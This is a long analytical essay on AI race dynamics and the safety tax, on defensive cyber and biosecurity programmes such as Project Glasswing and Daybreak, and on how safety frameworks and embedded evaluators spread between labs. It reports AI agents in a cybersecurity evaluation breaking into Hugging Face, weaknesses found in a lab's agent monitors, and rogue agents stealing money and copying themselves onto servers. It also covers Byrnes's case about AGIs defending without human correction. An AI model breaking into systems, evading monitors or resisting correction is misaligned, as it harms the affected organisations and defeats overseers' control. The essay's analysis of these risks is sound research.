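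If a leader shares a flawed safety method, the mistake could spread to everyone. Sharing the method could do more harm than keeping it secret if followers who would otherwise have waited go ahead because they believe the method makes it safe.

### The safety tax

Even if the leader finds a safety method that works, followers still need to learn it, have the resources to use it, and want to use it.

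Learning a safety method may be the easiest part of adopting it. The training data that Sonnet found for Opus consisted of about 2,400 examples made from simple templates and public datasets, and a developer could publish a similar dataset in an afternoon. Carlsmith notes that sharing safety research can sometimes reveal secrets about how the leader builds its models, but he thinks this is probably manageable. A method that needs thousands of trusted AI researchers to adapt it to each new model would be harder to pass on.

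*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) defines the *safety tax* as the extra cost of deploying an aligned AI system instead of an equivalent unaligned one, and credits the term to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. In the paper's model of a race, a developer's chance of winning is its own performance divided by the total performance of everyone in the race. The model can therefore be used to compare a follower who loses 5% of performance by using the safe method with one who loses 50%.

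Assume that the follower has one equally capable rival, who doesn't use the method. The follower's chance of winning falls from 50% to 0.95/1.95, or about 49%, if the method costs 5%. It falls to 0.5/1.5, or about 33%, if the method costs 50%. Now suppose the method completely removes the risk u that the follower's own system causes a catastrophe. On a scale where winning is worth 1, losing is worth 0 and a catastrophe is worth −d, the follower gains from using the method if

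u > (½ − q) / (½ + d)

where q is its chance of winning with the method. The rival's risk cancels out.

| | Method costs 5% | Method costs 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning with the method | 49% | 33% |
| Risk that justifies using it, if a catastrophe is no worse than losing (d = 0) | 2.6% | 33% |
| Risk that justifies using it, if a catastrophe is as bad as winning is good (d = 1) | 0.9% | 11% |

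A follower would use the 5% method if it took the danger even slightly seriously. A follower that cared only about winning would use the 50% method only if it thought its own system had at least a one in three chance of causing a catastrophe. Greenblatt's guess for a developer making a token effort was below that, at 25%, but it covered only AI no smarter than people. Gan cites a later Greenblatt estimate of 75% for a whole takeoff with almost no safety effort, which is well above one in three. If the leader already has the 50% method, the most useful thing it can do with the rest of its lead may be to bring that percentage down.

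If losing 50% of performance means needing twice the computing power, then at the rate Carlsmith cites, the safe method sets a follower back eight months, twice the average gap Epoch AI reports between open and closed models. A 5% loss sets it back less than three weeks.

If every developer uses the method, none falls behind the others, but a slow or expensive method gives each of them a strong incentive to cheat. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) describes a race in which two safe developers share the benefit equally. An unsafe developer that is twice as fast as a safe one takes two thirds of the benefit, unless it is caught, in which case the safe developer takes everything. The unsafe developer therefore does better on average unless its chance of being caught is above 25%, and that threshold rises if safety also costs money.

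Formal work on this problem goes back at least to a 2016 model by Armstrong and colleagues, which *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) summarises. Firms in that model cut safety to improve their chance of winning, which encourages their competitors to cut it too. Jensen and colleagues add that the size of an advantage matters. If one developer gets computing power cheaply enough, it can win easily while being as safe as it likes, so the risk of disaster falls towards zero. But a small advantage can increase the risk when the safety tax is high, because the developer's performance grows faster than its safety. Giving cheap computing power to a developer that is only slightly more cautious than its rivals often increases the risk too.

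This supports preferring a large lead to a small one. However, the model has everyone choose at the same time and ends the contest when somebody wins, so it leaves out a follower who arrives a year later.

### Followers who don't want it

The followers who most need a safe method may be the least willing to use it. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that participants who were behind in a simplified race were more inclined to choose the unsafe option, and that participants also responded to their opponent's last move. Results from a game may not carry over to AI companies, but followers are behind by definition, and a leader that stays far ahead to make time for safety research may add to the pressure on them. Some developers may also not believe in the danger, and a follower that thinks its risk is zero won't accept even a 5% penalty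 for using a safe method.

Companies that do adopt better safety methods may respond by going faster. In one version of Gan's model, safety research becomes 25% more productive for every company. This would cut the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 63% if nobody changed speed, but the companies put more of their computing power into capability research, and the risk falls only to 66%. Across the larger improvements he tried, faster racing cancelled up to about a third of the benefit, though safety research still helps a lot in this model.

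The hazard-rate model shows how much incomplete adoption could matter. Suppose ten followers contribute equally to a combined hazard of 0.1 a year, and nine adopt a method that works perfectly. The hazard falls to 0.01, and the ten-year risk drops from 63% to about 10%, a large reduction for a leader to achieve without coercion. But if the last follower never adopts the method, the risk over a century is still 63%. Making the method cheaper might persuade that follower to adopt it, unless the follower wants to do harm. Someone who wants to build a biological weapon would welcome an AI system that reliably does what its user intends.

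## Defensive technology: making followers' systems less dangerous

Hardening means making computers, health systems and institutions harder to attack, so that a dangerous AI does less damage. Unlike a safety method, it protects people even if followers don't cooperate. A hospital with up-to-date software and clean air is safer both from a careless developer's AI and from a terrorist whose AI follows orders. In the hazard formula, n × c × d, hardening lowers d, the chance that a release ends in an irreversible catastrophe. Because it doesn't restrict what followers build, hardening is the main non-coercive answer to the claim that a lead only delays the danger.

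The leader can design a defence, but software companies, hospitals, governments and millions of computer owners have to install it, most of them before the first careless follower catches up.

### Karnofsky's plan

Karnofsky's plan for Magma, his imaginary AI company, includes what he calls "defense/deterrence/hardening". Besides patching security holes, Magma would search the data it has access to for signs that misaligned systems are active. It would also sell or give away safe AI for as many ordinary jobs as possible. A misaligned system that needed money would then have to compete for work with safe systems already doing it, and developers of unsafe systems would find it harder to make a profit.

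He hopes this advantage will reinforce itself. Customers and governments would trust the safe systems and use them widely, which would bring their developers more money and computing power. Those developers would then use their AI to build the next generation and keep it safe. No single company would have to stay ahead forever, as long as the cautious developers stayed ahead as a group.

Karnofsky also says this could fail if safety methods stop working as systems become more capable, which would make it harder to keep the safe systems competitive. It could also fail if incautious developers spend more and pull ahead, or if attack is so much easier than defence that dangerous systems would cause a catastrophe even when the safe ones had several times their resources.

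That last possibility is the most troubling for a protective lead, because the leader could do everything right and still fail. It depends on the *offence-defence balance*, which is roughly how many resources a defender needs to counter a given amount of an attacker's. Cautious developers with ten times the resources of the careless ones would be safe if defence took three times the resources of attack, but not if it took thirty times. In that case, Karnofsky thinks governments may have to suppress dangerous AI projects worldwide, with cyberattacks or the threat of military force if necessary. His plan therefore avoids coercion only if cautious developers have enough resources to defend against careless ones.

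### Defensive accelerationism and societal adaptation

In 2023, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed something similar that doesn't give one company such a large role. His *defensive accelerationism*, or d/acc, means speeding up the technologies that help defenders more than attackers, instead of speeding up or slowing down everything. The "d" can also stand for decentralisation, which is in tension with relying on one powerful company for protection. A protective lead fits this approach only if the leader shares its defensive technology freely.

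In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) set out a more systematic framework for adaptation, which they define as reducing the expected harm from an AI capability without changing who has it. They compare this to adapting to climate change, as opposed to cutting emissions. Their argument starts from the falling cost of AI. Training GPT-3 in 2020 took at least an estimated $4.6 million of computing, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth as much. As more people become able to build a dangerous system, controlling all of them becomes harder, and some will leave out the safeguards.

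Adaptation can work at several points, which Bernardi and colleagues call avoidance, defence and remedy. Suppose a criminal tries to steal an arms manufacturer's files by using AI to write convincing emails. For the company, avoidance could mean making its employees' contact details harder to find. Defence could mean training employees to recognise such emails and requiring a colleague's approval to open sensitive files. Remedy could mean keeping some false documents on its servers, so that the stolen files are less useful.

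Remedies are worth less in the acute risk period because nobody can repair an irreversible catastrophe. They still matter if a small disaster could grow into a large one. Backup power in hospitals, for example, could stop an attack on the electricity grid from causing a medical emergency.

Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a cycle in which society assesses the risks, chooses responses, carries them out and measures whether they worked. This can be very slow. They note that society took decades to act against smoking after people widely understood the danger. If the cycle takes longer than the gap between generations of AI, society will always be preparing for models that have already been superseded. A lead lets the cycle start earlier, and they suggest using it to have frontier models find and fix security flaws before widely available models can exploit them.

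### How fast people can install a defence

The defences differ a lot in what they require and from whom.

| Defence | Does it work against an unknown threat? | What takes the time | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software patch | No, it fixes a particular flaw | Confirming the flaw, writing and testing the patch, installing it everywhere | Software makers and everyone who runs the software |
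| Vaccine | Usually not | Trials, manufacture and injections | Drug companies, regulators, health services and the public |
| Respirators and other protective equipment | Yes | Building a stockpile, then noticing the outbreak in time | Governments, employers and the people who wear it |
| Air filtration | Yes, against airborne pathogens | Fitting equipment building by building | Owners, builders and whoever pays |
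| Labels showing where media came from | Yes | Updating devices and getting people to check | Device makers, platforms and the public |
| Monitoring for rogue AI agents | Partly | Agreeing what to look for and covering enough providers | Cloud and payment companies, AI developers and police |

A lead of a few months could probably help most with *cyberattacks*. A patch costs almost nothing to copy, and a follower's model that is only as good as the leader's old one should find few serious flaws that the leader's model missed. The defence works, roughly, if

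time to find + time to fix + time to install < length of the lead

Patching has to be repeated for each new generation of models, because a more capable model finds flaws that the last one missed. Rewriting old programs in languages that prevent common memory errors would protect them for longer, since it removes a whole class of flaws at once, but it takes much more work than patching.

The closest thing to a patch for a *biological attack* is a vaccine, which takes far longer. Scientists published the genome of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, and British regulators authorised the first vaccine to complete a large trial that December. This was extraordinarily fast for a vaccine, but it still took longer than most measured leads in AI have lasted, and most of the world then waited months or years for a dose. Better AI might not have saved much of that time, because Moderna settled on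 its vaccine design within days of seeing the genome, and trials and manufacturing took most of the rest of the year.

Respirators and air filters work against pathogens nobody has identified, and filters work before anyone notices an outbreak. But factories have to make them, and fitting filters in a country's offices, schools and trains would probably take years, however good the leader's AI is at designing them. A government could stockpile respirators for essential workers much sooner. None of this requires a lead in AI, so a government that takes the threat seriously has little reason to wait for one.

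Companies that sell synthetic DNA can also quickly make biological attacks harder by checking orders for dangerous sequences. There are far fewer of these companies than buildings, but an attacker needs only one supplier that doesn't check, so complete coverage would probably take a law.

Defences against *manipulation* depend more on people's habits than on equipment. For elections, Bernardi and colleagues suggest public awareness campaigns, labels for authentic media and proof that a human is behind each social media account. A platform could introduce the last of these within months, but teaching the public what to distrust would take much longer. But a misaligned system may need to fool only one engineer with the right password. Requiring two people to approve dangerous actions would help, and a company could introduce this rule in weeks without outside permission.

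A *rogue AI agent*, one outside anyone's control, needs computers to run on and usually money to pay for them. Cloud companies could check who is renting their chips, payment companies could look for suspicious transfers, and AI developers could look for stolen copies of their models. The largest providers could start doing this during a short lead, but the agent could move to a provider that doesn't check, or hack into other people's computers. Some people want a worldwide "AI immune system" of this kind, but they disagree about whether it could work without force.

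### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

In April 2026, Anthropic tried something close to the cybersecurity part of Magma's plan. Its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and Anthropic didn't think any company had safeguards strong enough to prevent the misuse of such a model. So it withheld the model from the public and gave selected defenders access through Project Glasswing. Twelve companies joined at the launch, including Apple, Amazon, Cisco and Microsoft, according to Help Net Security's *May 2026 Patch Tuesday forecast* (2026). Anthropic put the number of initial partners at about 50.

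The model found flaws very quickly. Anthropic reported in *Project Glasswing*, an update of 22 May 2026, that the partners had together found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 two versions earlier.

On 2 June, Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, many of them in industries such as power, water and healthcare. It estimated that a major attack on most of these partners could affect more than 100 million people. But Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) also estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers will probably need the most advanced cyber tools. That is roughly a thousand times as many as the programme had given access.

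The best public record of what happened next covers open-source software, which anyone can reuse and volunteers often maintain. The May figures below come from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), which reproduces them from Anthropic's website. The November figures come from Anthropic (2026).

| Open-source flaws found by Claude | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
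|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |
| Remaining | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of flaws patched doubled from 6% to 12%, but the backlog tripled. Maintainers patched 532 flaws in a little over five months. At that rate, they would need almost four more years to clear the backlog, even if nobody reported another flaw.

These figures probably overstate the problem. Maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it, so Anthropic may miss some patches. Many of the reports were also quite new in November, and the convention is to give maintainers 90 days before publishing the details.

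Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, draws a much harsher conclusion. He compared the 37,966 flaws that Anthropic said it had found with the only 217 that its public ledger marked as fixed, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). This comparison is unfair to Anthropic in two ways. The larger number counts "candidates", which Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines as each distinct crash or hypothesis before anyone has checked it. The smaller number is well below Anthropic's own count of 629. The ledger also trailed the company's other figures in June, when VulnCheck found 27 fixes in it although Anthropic claimed 88 published advisories.

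Garrity's claim that the programme shifts work onto maintainers has better support. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program cURL, received 45 reports and had analysed 34 of them by early November. Nineteen weren't vulnerabilities, and he had confirmed six as low severity. But Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026) reports that penetration testers checked 97 severe findings from 48 projects and judged only one invalid, although another 11 were duplicates. Maintainers of some projects may therefore find the reports far more useful than Stenberg did.

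Even good reports take time to deal with. By May, some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down, although a severe flaw took only two weeks to patch on average. A six-month lead is long enough to patch one such flaw, but not thousands if the same few volunteers have to patch them all. Anthropic had a backlog too. Its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that the company had found over 29,000 candidate flaws, of which people had reviewed only about 6,000. The new service skips human review and sends findings directly to maintainers who opt in, which speeds up reporting but leaves the maintainers to check the findings.

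Companies fix flaws in their own code faster than open-source maintainers do. In the three weeks after Anthropic released a security product to business customers, those customers used it with Claude Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 flaws. The difference in speed suggests that paying people to fix open-source software would help at least as much as a better model for finding its flaws.

### OpenAI's Daybreak and the next models

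OpenAI's programme for defenders, Daybreak, also has a restricted list of users. Its partners include Accenture, Check Point, Cisco, CrowdStrike and IBM, according to ITPro's *OpenAI expands 'Daybreak' cyber program*. CyberMaterial reported that in June 2026 about 30 partners had the full version of GPT-5.5-Cyber, OpenAI's specialised model at the time. OpenAI said that month that a related tool had scanned more than 30,000 codebases since March, and that human reviewers had marked over 70,000 findings as fixed. That figure isn't comparable with Anthropic's 629, because it isn't limited to open-source projects that wait for volunteers, and marking a finding as fixed is not the same as an outsider confirming a serious flaw and its patch.

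In August, OpenAI divided access into two tiers. Daybreak Blue removes some safeguards from its general models for approved defenders, while Daybreak Red provides specialised models such as GPT-5.6-Cyber. Users must verify their identity, make legal declarations and accept monitoring. The company used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find more than 400 flaws that could give an attacker greater control of a computer, all in the kernel (core program) of one popular operating system. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) gives no figure for how many had been fixed.

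The same announcement shows how much less help defenders outside the programme get. On OpenAI's own test of advanced security requests, GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95%, compared with 1.5% for the ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol, or 2% with Daybreak Blue access. The low figures are partly intended, because many of these requests would also be useful to a criminal. But Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders had faced high refusal rates across the leading models. A small town's water company is less likely than Cisco to pass the vetting quickly or to have anyone free to apply. OpenAI has committed $1 billion in subsidised access over six months for local governments, infrastructure operators, community banks and nonprofits. This should help with the price, but these organisations will still need people to install the fixes.

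OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra next, in September, and Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get its full cyber capabilities. In OpenAI's tests, which used Daybreak Blue access rather than the default settings, Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a benchmark for turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a second test from more recently disclosed flaws. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unreported flaws.

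Mythos Preview was the strongest model on ExploitBench in May, but a competitor overtook it on this measure within about four months. This did little harm because the competitor also restricted access. However, Anthropic had warned in June that many other companies would have similar models within six to twelve months and might release them without safeguards. If AISI's measured cyber lag of four to seven months also applies to Mythos Preview, an open-weight model would match its April abilities between August and November 2026. The lead gave Anthropic time to find a great many open-source flaws, but was too short for maintainers to fix most of them. By early November, as far as Anthropic knew, they had patched only about an eighth of those it had reported to them.

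### After the patch

A patch protects people only after they install it. Microsoft released more than 5,100 security fixes in the first eleven months of 2026, compared with about 100 a month in 2025, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026). Administrators can't install everything at once, because a bad update can break a working system. One of Microsoft's April updates could leave some servers stuck restarting. Some reliable fixes also take a lot of work. Hackaday explains that to fix a serious Java flaw that became public in November, companies have to replace the software everywhere they run it, and their usual tools for finding vulnerable components won't detect the flaw.

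A patch also shows attackers where the flaw was. They have long compared old and new versions of a program to see what changed, and AI can now do this for them. According to Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026), Google found at least one criminal or state operation that no longer needs a human to turn a new patch into a working attack. Keeping a flaw secret until everyone is ready to patch it may not work either, because someone else may find it in the meantime. The developers of OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers, have seen several cases in which AI found a flaw and another researcher then found it independently.

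So far, attackers seem to have used very few of the new flaws. Of roughly 95,000 that researchers catalogued in 2026, only about 200 were on the US government's list of known exploited vulnerabilities by mid-November. The backlog may therefore be much less dangerous than its size suggests, and defenders can start with the flaws on that list. But one reason attackers ignored most flaws may be that turning a flaw into an attack used to take skilled labour, and cheap AI labour would remove that limit.

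Defenders could use AI to speed up patch installation too. Canonical, the company behind the Ubuntu operating system, now lets paying customers install AI-written patches before its engineers have finished reviewing them. Customers who do this get protection sooner but have to trust the AI more.

### Byrnes's objections

Well before any of these programmes, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argued in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (2022) that good AGIs would often fail to protect the world from bad ones. Attack may be easier than defence, people may not trust a good AGI enough to let it act, and responsible owners may be reluctant to use it aggressively. He doubts that better cybersecurity, international coordination or a more resilient society would be enough.

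*Attackers may have the advantage* because they need only one way in, while defenders have to close every one. If defences stop 99% of attempts and the attempts are independent, a hundred attempts still have a 63% chance of at least one success. But a single break-in is rarely a catastrophe, and defenders can add further layers. An attack that has to get past three independent layers, each of which stops 80% of attacks, succeeds less than 1% of the time. The layers may not be independent, though, especially if they all rely on the same AI model. Defenders can also inspect their own code and machines before anyone attacks, and they can openly raise money, hire people and call the police.

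*People may not trust defensive AI*, and they have good reason to be careful. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. GPT-5.6-Cyber wasn't involved, but OpenAI acknowledges that models with reduced safeguards carry risks from misalignment as well as misuse. It advises Daybreak users to keep these models away from sensitive systems and the open internet. That advice seems sensible, but it limits how quickly the models can defend the systems that matter most.

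Some defensive work doesn't require much trust in the AI that does it. An engineer can run a proposed attack to see whether it works, then test the patch against it. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, whose software encrypts much of the internet's traffic, said that a report with a real exploit attached is "basically job done for an engineer". People can also test an air filter regardless of what designed it. Byrnes's objection applies much more strongly to a defensive AI that has to act within seconds, perhaps by shutting down part of a network, because nobody would have time to check its decision.

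*Law-abiding defenders can't do everything an attacker can.* A rogue agent can break into computers, steal money and copy itself to any server it can reach. A company's defensive AI can remove the agent from a customer's server if the customer agrees, but it generally can't break into a stranger's server to remove it. Police might be able to, but usually only in their own country and only if the agent or its owner had broken the law. Governments could give defensive AI wider powers, but people may reasonably fear an AI that can enter any computer in the world, even if it is aligned.

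The balance between attack and defence also differs between threats. Cybersecurity probably favours attackers now, but fast patching or mathematical proofs that programs work as intended could change this. It is hard to say who has the advantage in manipulation, because AI might help people check claims as well as invent them. Biology looks worst for defenders, since an attacker may need to release a pathogen only once, while protecting everybody takes factories and years of work.

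Strong defences in one area don't make up for weak defences in another if an attacker could cause a catastrophe through either. Suppose defences would stop 99% of catastrophic cyberattacks but only half of catastrophic biological ones. An attacker capable of both will choose biology, so d is close to 50%, and improving the cyber figure to 99.9% hardly changes it. Project Glasswing could therefore succeed completely without ending the acute risk period. It would do more good against attackers who can only use computers, and against a rogue agent that has to steal money or computing power before it can do anything else.

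Byrnes thinks only extreme measures would be enough. People could forcibly prevent anyone from building AGI, or build friendly AGIs that defend the world without letting humans correct them. Or they could set up an enormous defence system after a first AGI disaster, if they survived it. Even these seem unlikely to him. His conclusion is probably too strong for careless developers' systems that are only slightly dangerous, since ordinary hardening could stop many of them. It is harder to dismiss for systems that can design new weapons, because defences would have to anticipate weapons nobody has thought of.

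Stopping such a system before its release would avoid most of these difficulties, but having a better defensive AI doesn't give the leader any right to do this. If the developer is breaking no law, the leader has to persuade the developer to stop or persuade a government to require it to.

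## Safety norms: whether rivals copy a cautious leader

A leader that can't order other developers to be careful can still set an example, as Anthropic hopes to do with its "race to the top". If the leader adopts a precaution and keeps making money, staff, customers and regulators may come to expect the same from its rivals, and a company that refuses may lose recruits or contracts. If this works, it lowers the hazard formula's c, the chance that a developer releases a dangerous system in a given year, without coercion.

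### How a precaution spreads

Amodei says many people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice it is known for. He asks them to give this reason to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He says customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

This claim comes from the man who runs the strategy, and he doesn't say which practices spread this way or to whom. Zvi Mowshowitz likes the idea but worries that candidates may praise the practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which would lead the other company to overestimate how much it matters to recruits. That would help the norm spread until the other company noticed.

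In a simple threshold model, a small change in one company's costs can determine whether any rivals copy the leader. Suppose that refusing a precaution costs a company 1% of its revenue for each competitor that has already adopted it. The leader adopts it, and the other four companies would have to spend 0.5%, 1.5%, 2.5% and 6% of their revenue to do the same. The first follows the leader, since 0.5% is less than 1%. Refusing now costs 2%, so the second follows, and then the third. The fourth holds out, because refusing costs it 4% and adopting would cost 6%. But if the first company's cost had been 1.5% instead of 0.5%, nobody would have followed the leader. A leader that makes a precaution slightly cheaper can therefore lead several rivals to adopt it, though probably not the company with the highest cost.

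Amodei thinks the leading company can do more to raise its rivals' safety standards, but he admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. There are good reasons to think he is right about the leader's influence. When a struggling company adopts a precaution, its rivals may blame the precaution for its struggles. Customers will also put up with more from the leader, such as identity checks, if no other company sells anything as good. And the leader usually encounters a new danger first, so other companies start from its rules when they write their own.

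A company in second place could also do much of this. Any company can publish a safety method or an honest account of its risks, and a regulator can adopt a good rule no matter who wrote it. The second-place company can also attract people who had offers from the leader.

A precaution may also use up the lead that was supposed to persuade rivals to copy it. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a newsletter article very critical of Anthropic, Amodei wrote in October 2026 that holding back Mythos had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Anthropic also warned investors in its prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. A rival could reasonably read both statements as evidence that caution puts a developer at a competitive disadvantage.

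### Safety frameworks

The norm with the longest record is the *frontier safety framework*, a document in which a developer says which dangerous capabilities it will test its models for, and which safeguards it will have in place before it continues developing or deploying a model with those capabilities. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024.

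Later that month, at an international AI summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks of their own and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below thresholds they had set. By the Paris summit in February 2025, Anthropic counted more than sixteen companies with such commitments. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which an international panel of experts wrote for governments, counts twelve companies that published or updated a framework during 2025, so it seems that fewer companies have published frameworks than promised them.

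The documents are similar enough that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, maintains a comparison of their shared elements. This looks like a success for the race to the top, but Anthropic was not in the lead in September 2023, when OpenAI's GPT-4 was widely considered the best model available. The industry's most successful safety norm therefore began with a company that was behind, which supports the strategy of setting an example but weakens the argument that doing so requires a lead.

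Anthropic gave other companies an example to copy, but governments also deserve some of the credit because they set deadlines. Britain asked the leading companies to publish their safety policies before the summit it held in November 2023, and it co-hosted the summit in Seoul.

### Paper and practice

It is easier to check whether a company has a safety framework than whether it follows one, partly because the company can rewrite its own promises. Anthropic's original policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter safeguards at each level. Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. In May 2025, it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company hadn't kept its promise to define ASL-4.

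Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. It later added that its current policy did set capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete answered that the original promise also covered detailed tests to give early warning of the next level, and that these were missing. The change may well have been sensible, and Anthropic had disclosed it in a marked-up copy of the policy. But counting the companies that have frameworks would not have detected it.

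Outsiders have done some better checks. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models and published the results. This is encouraging from two close rivals, although they tested only models that were already public. In March 2026, METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and had found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic deserves credit for allowing the test, but a reader of its policy couldn't have known about those vulnerabilities.

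Even a careful outside review may depend on what the company chooses to share. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examines part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, notes that the report relies substantially on evidence the public can't see, including internal tests and a staff survey. METR had seen some of this evidence through other work with Anthropic. METR didn't review whether Anthropic was right to leave the evidence out. Mowshowitz doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that developers, including Anthropic, would find hard to game.

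### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic tried to start a norm that would make other safety norms easier to check. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed the company to giving a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". They would verify that Anthropic keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess its models and how it trains them. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks, but those supervisors answer to a regulator, whereas the AI companies choose their own evaluators.

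In a passage quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, the co-founder says that laws take time and that companies should set standards together in the meantime. He expects this to go better if permanent evaluators can verify the standards.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, quickly promised that his company would do the same. According to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*, Elon Musk of xAI replied "Dario is right" but didn't outline any policy. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support, according to the newsletter writer Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

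The first evaluator Anthropic named was the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture for the work and that the two companies already run a joint business group. That joint group made Accenture an awkward choice, because a group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant commercial business with the companies they assess.

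The arrangement with METR looks much stronger. METR's earlier work with Anthropic and OpenAI had included informal pilots, and *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* called for formal arrangements and guaranteed access. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees now had company hardware, office space and access to its internal systems. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what evaluators could publish, to protect their trade secrets. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that, under the final terms, Anthropic can't veto METR's findings. It can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public without revealing the redacted material. Evaluators in the lowest of Anthropic's three access tiers, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, still need the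 company's approval to publish.

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce as the assessors. Each has a specific job, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo, for example, will study whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards).

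The table compares the two programmes. The remarks by Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, come from Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

| | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Risks, incidents and the company's practices | A defined project for each assessor |
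| What they can see | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams see | What each project needs, which may include source code, training data and saved versions of a model |
| What they can't see | Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Internal Slack messages, according to Von Arx |
| Talking to staff | Anthropic says its embedded evaluators can | Only two of the four really seem able to, according to Von Arx |

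OpenAI's programme is broader in at least one respect, since some of its assessors may see source code, while Anthropic keeps its model architecture from METR. OpenAI's restrictions on who can talk freely to assessors are more worrying. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before they can discuss anything of substance, so an employee probably won't use this route to report that a manager ignored a safety rule. OpenAI answers that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

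Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme and the choice of assessors, but concludes that the programme doesn't meet Altman's promise. He points out that OpenAI presented it as fulfilling the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that AI companies signed in late September, and didn't mention the earlier pledge. So the norm spread from Anthropic to its closest rival in about two months, but in a weaker form. Anthropic's example was only one of the pressures on OpenAI, which was also still dealing with the consequences of its agents' attack on Hugging Face.

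In November, an outside group found that Anthropic was developing its AI systems twice as quickly as a year earlier, despite Amodei's calls for a slowdown, according to ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026). The finding can't have been welcome, but the public is better off knowing it. Even so, a company that is completely open with its evaluators can still develop AI too fast.

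At the end of that month, Amodei added another precaution for others to copy. Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Safety research is exempt, and Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic itself decides what qualifies. Outside the company, only an evaluator with good access could check those decisions, so rivals may not know whether they are being asked to match a real sacrifice.

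### Safeguards that depend on rivals

Companies have also written provisions about competitors into their safety frameworks. The Preparedness Framework that OpenAI published in April 2025 let the company adjust its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable ones. To do so, OpenAI would have to confirm that the danger had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Its safeguards would also have to remain more protective than the other developer's.

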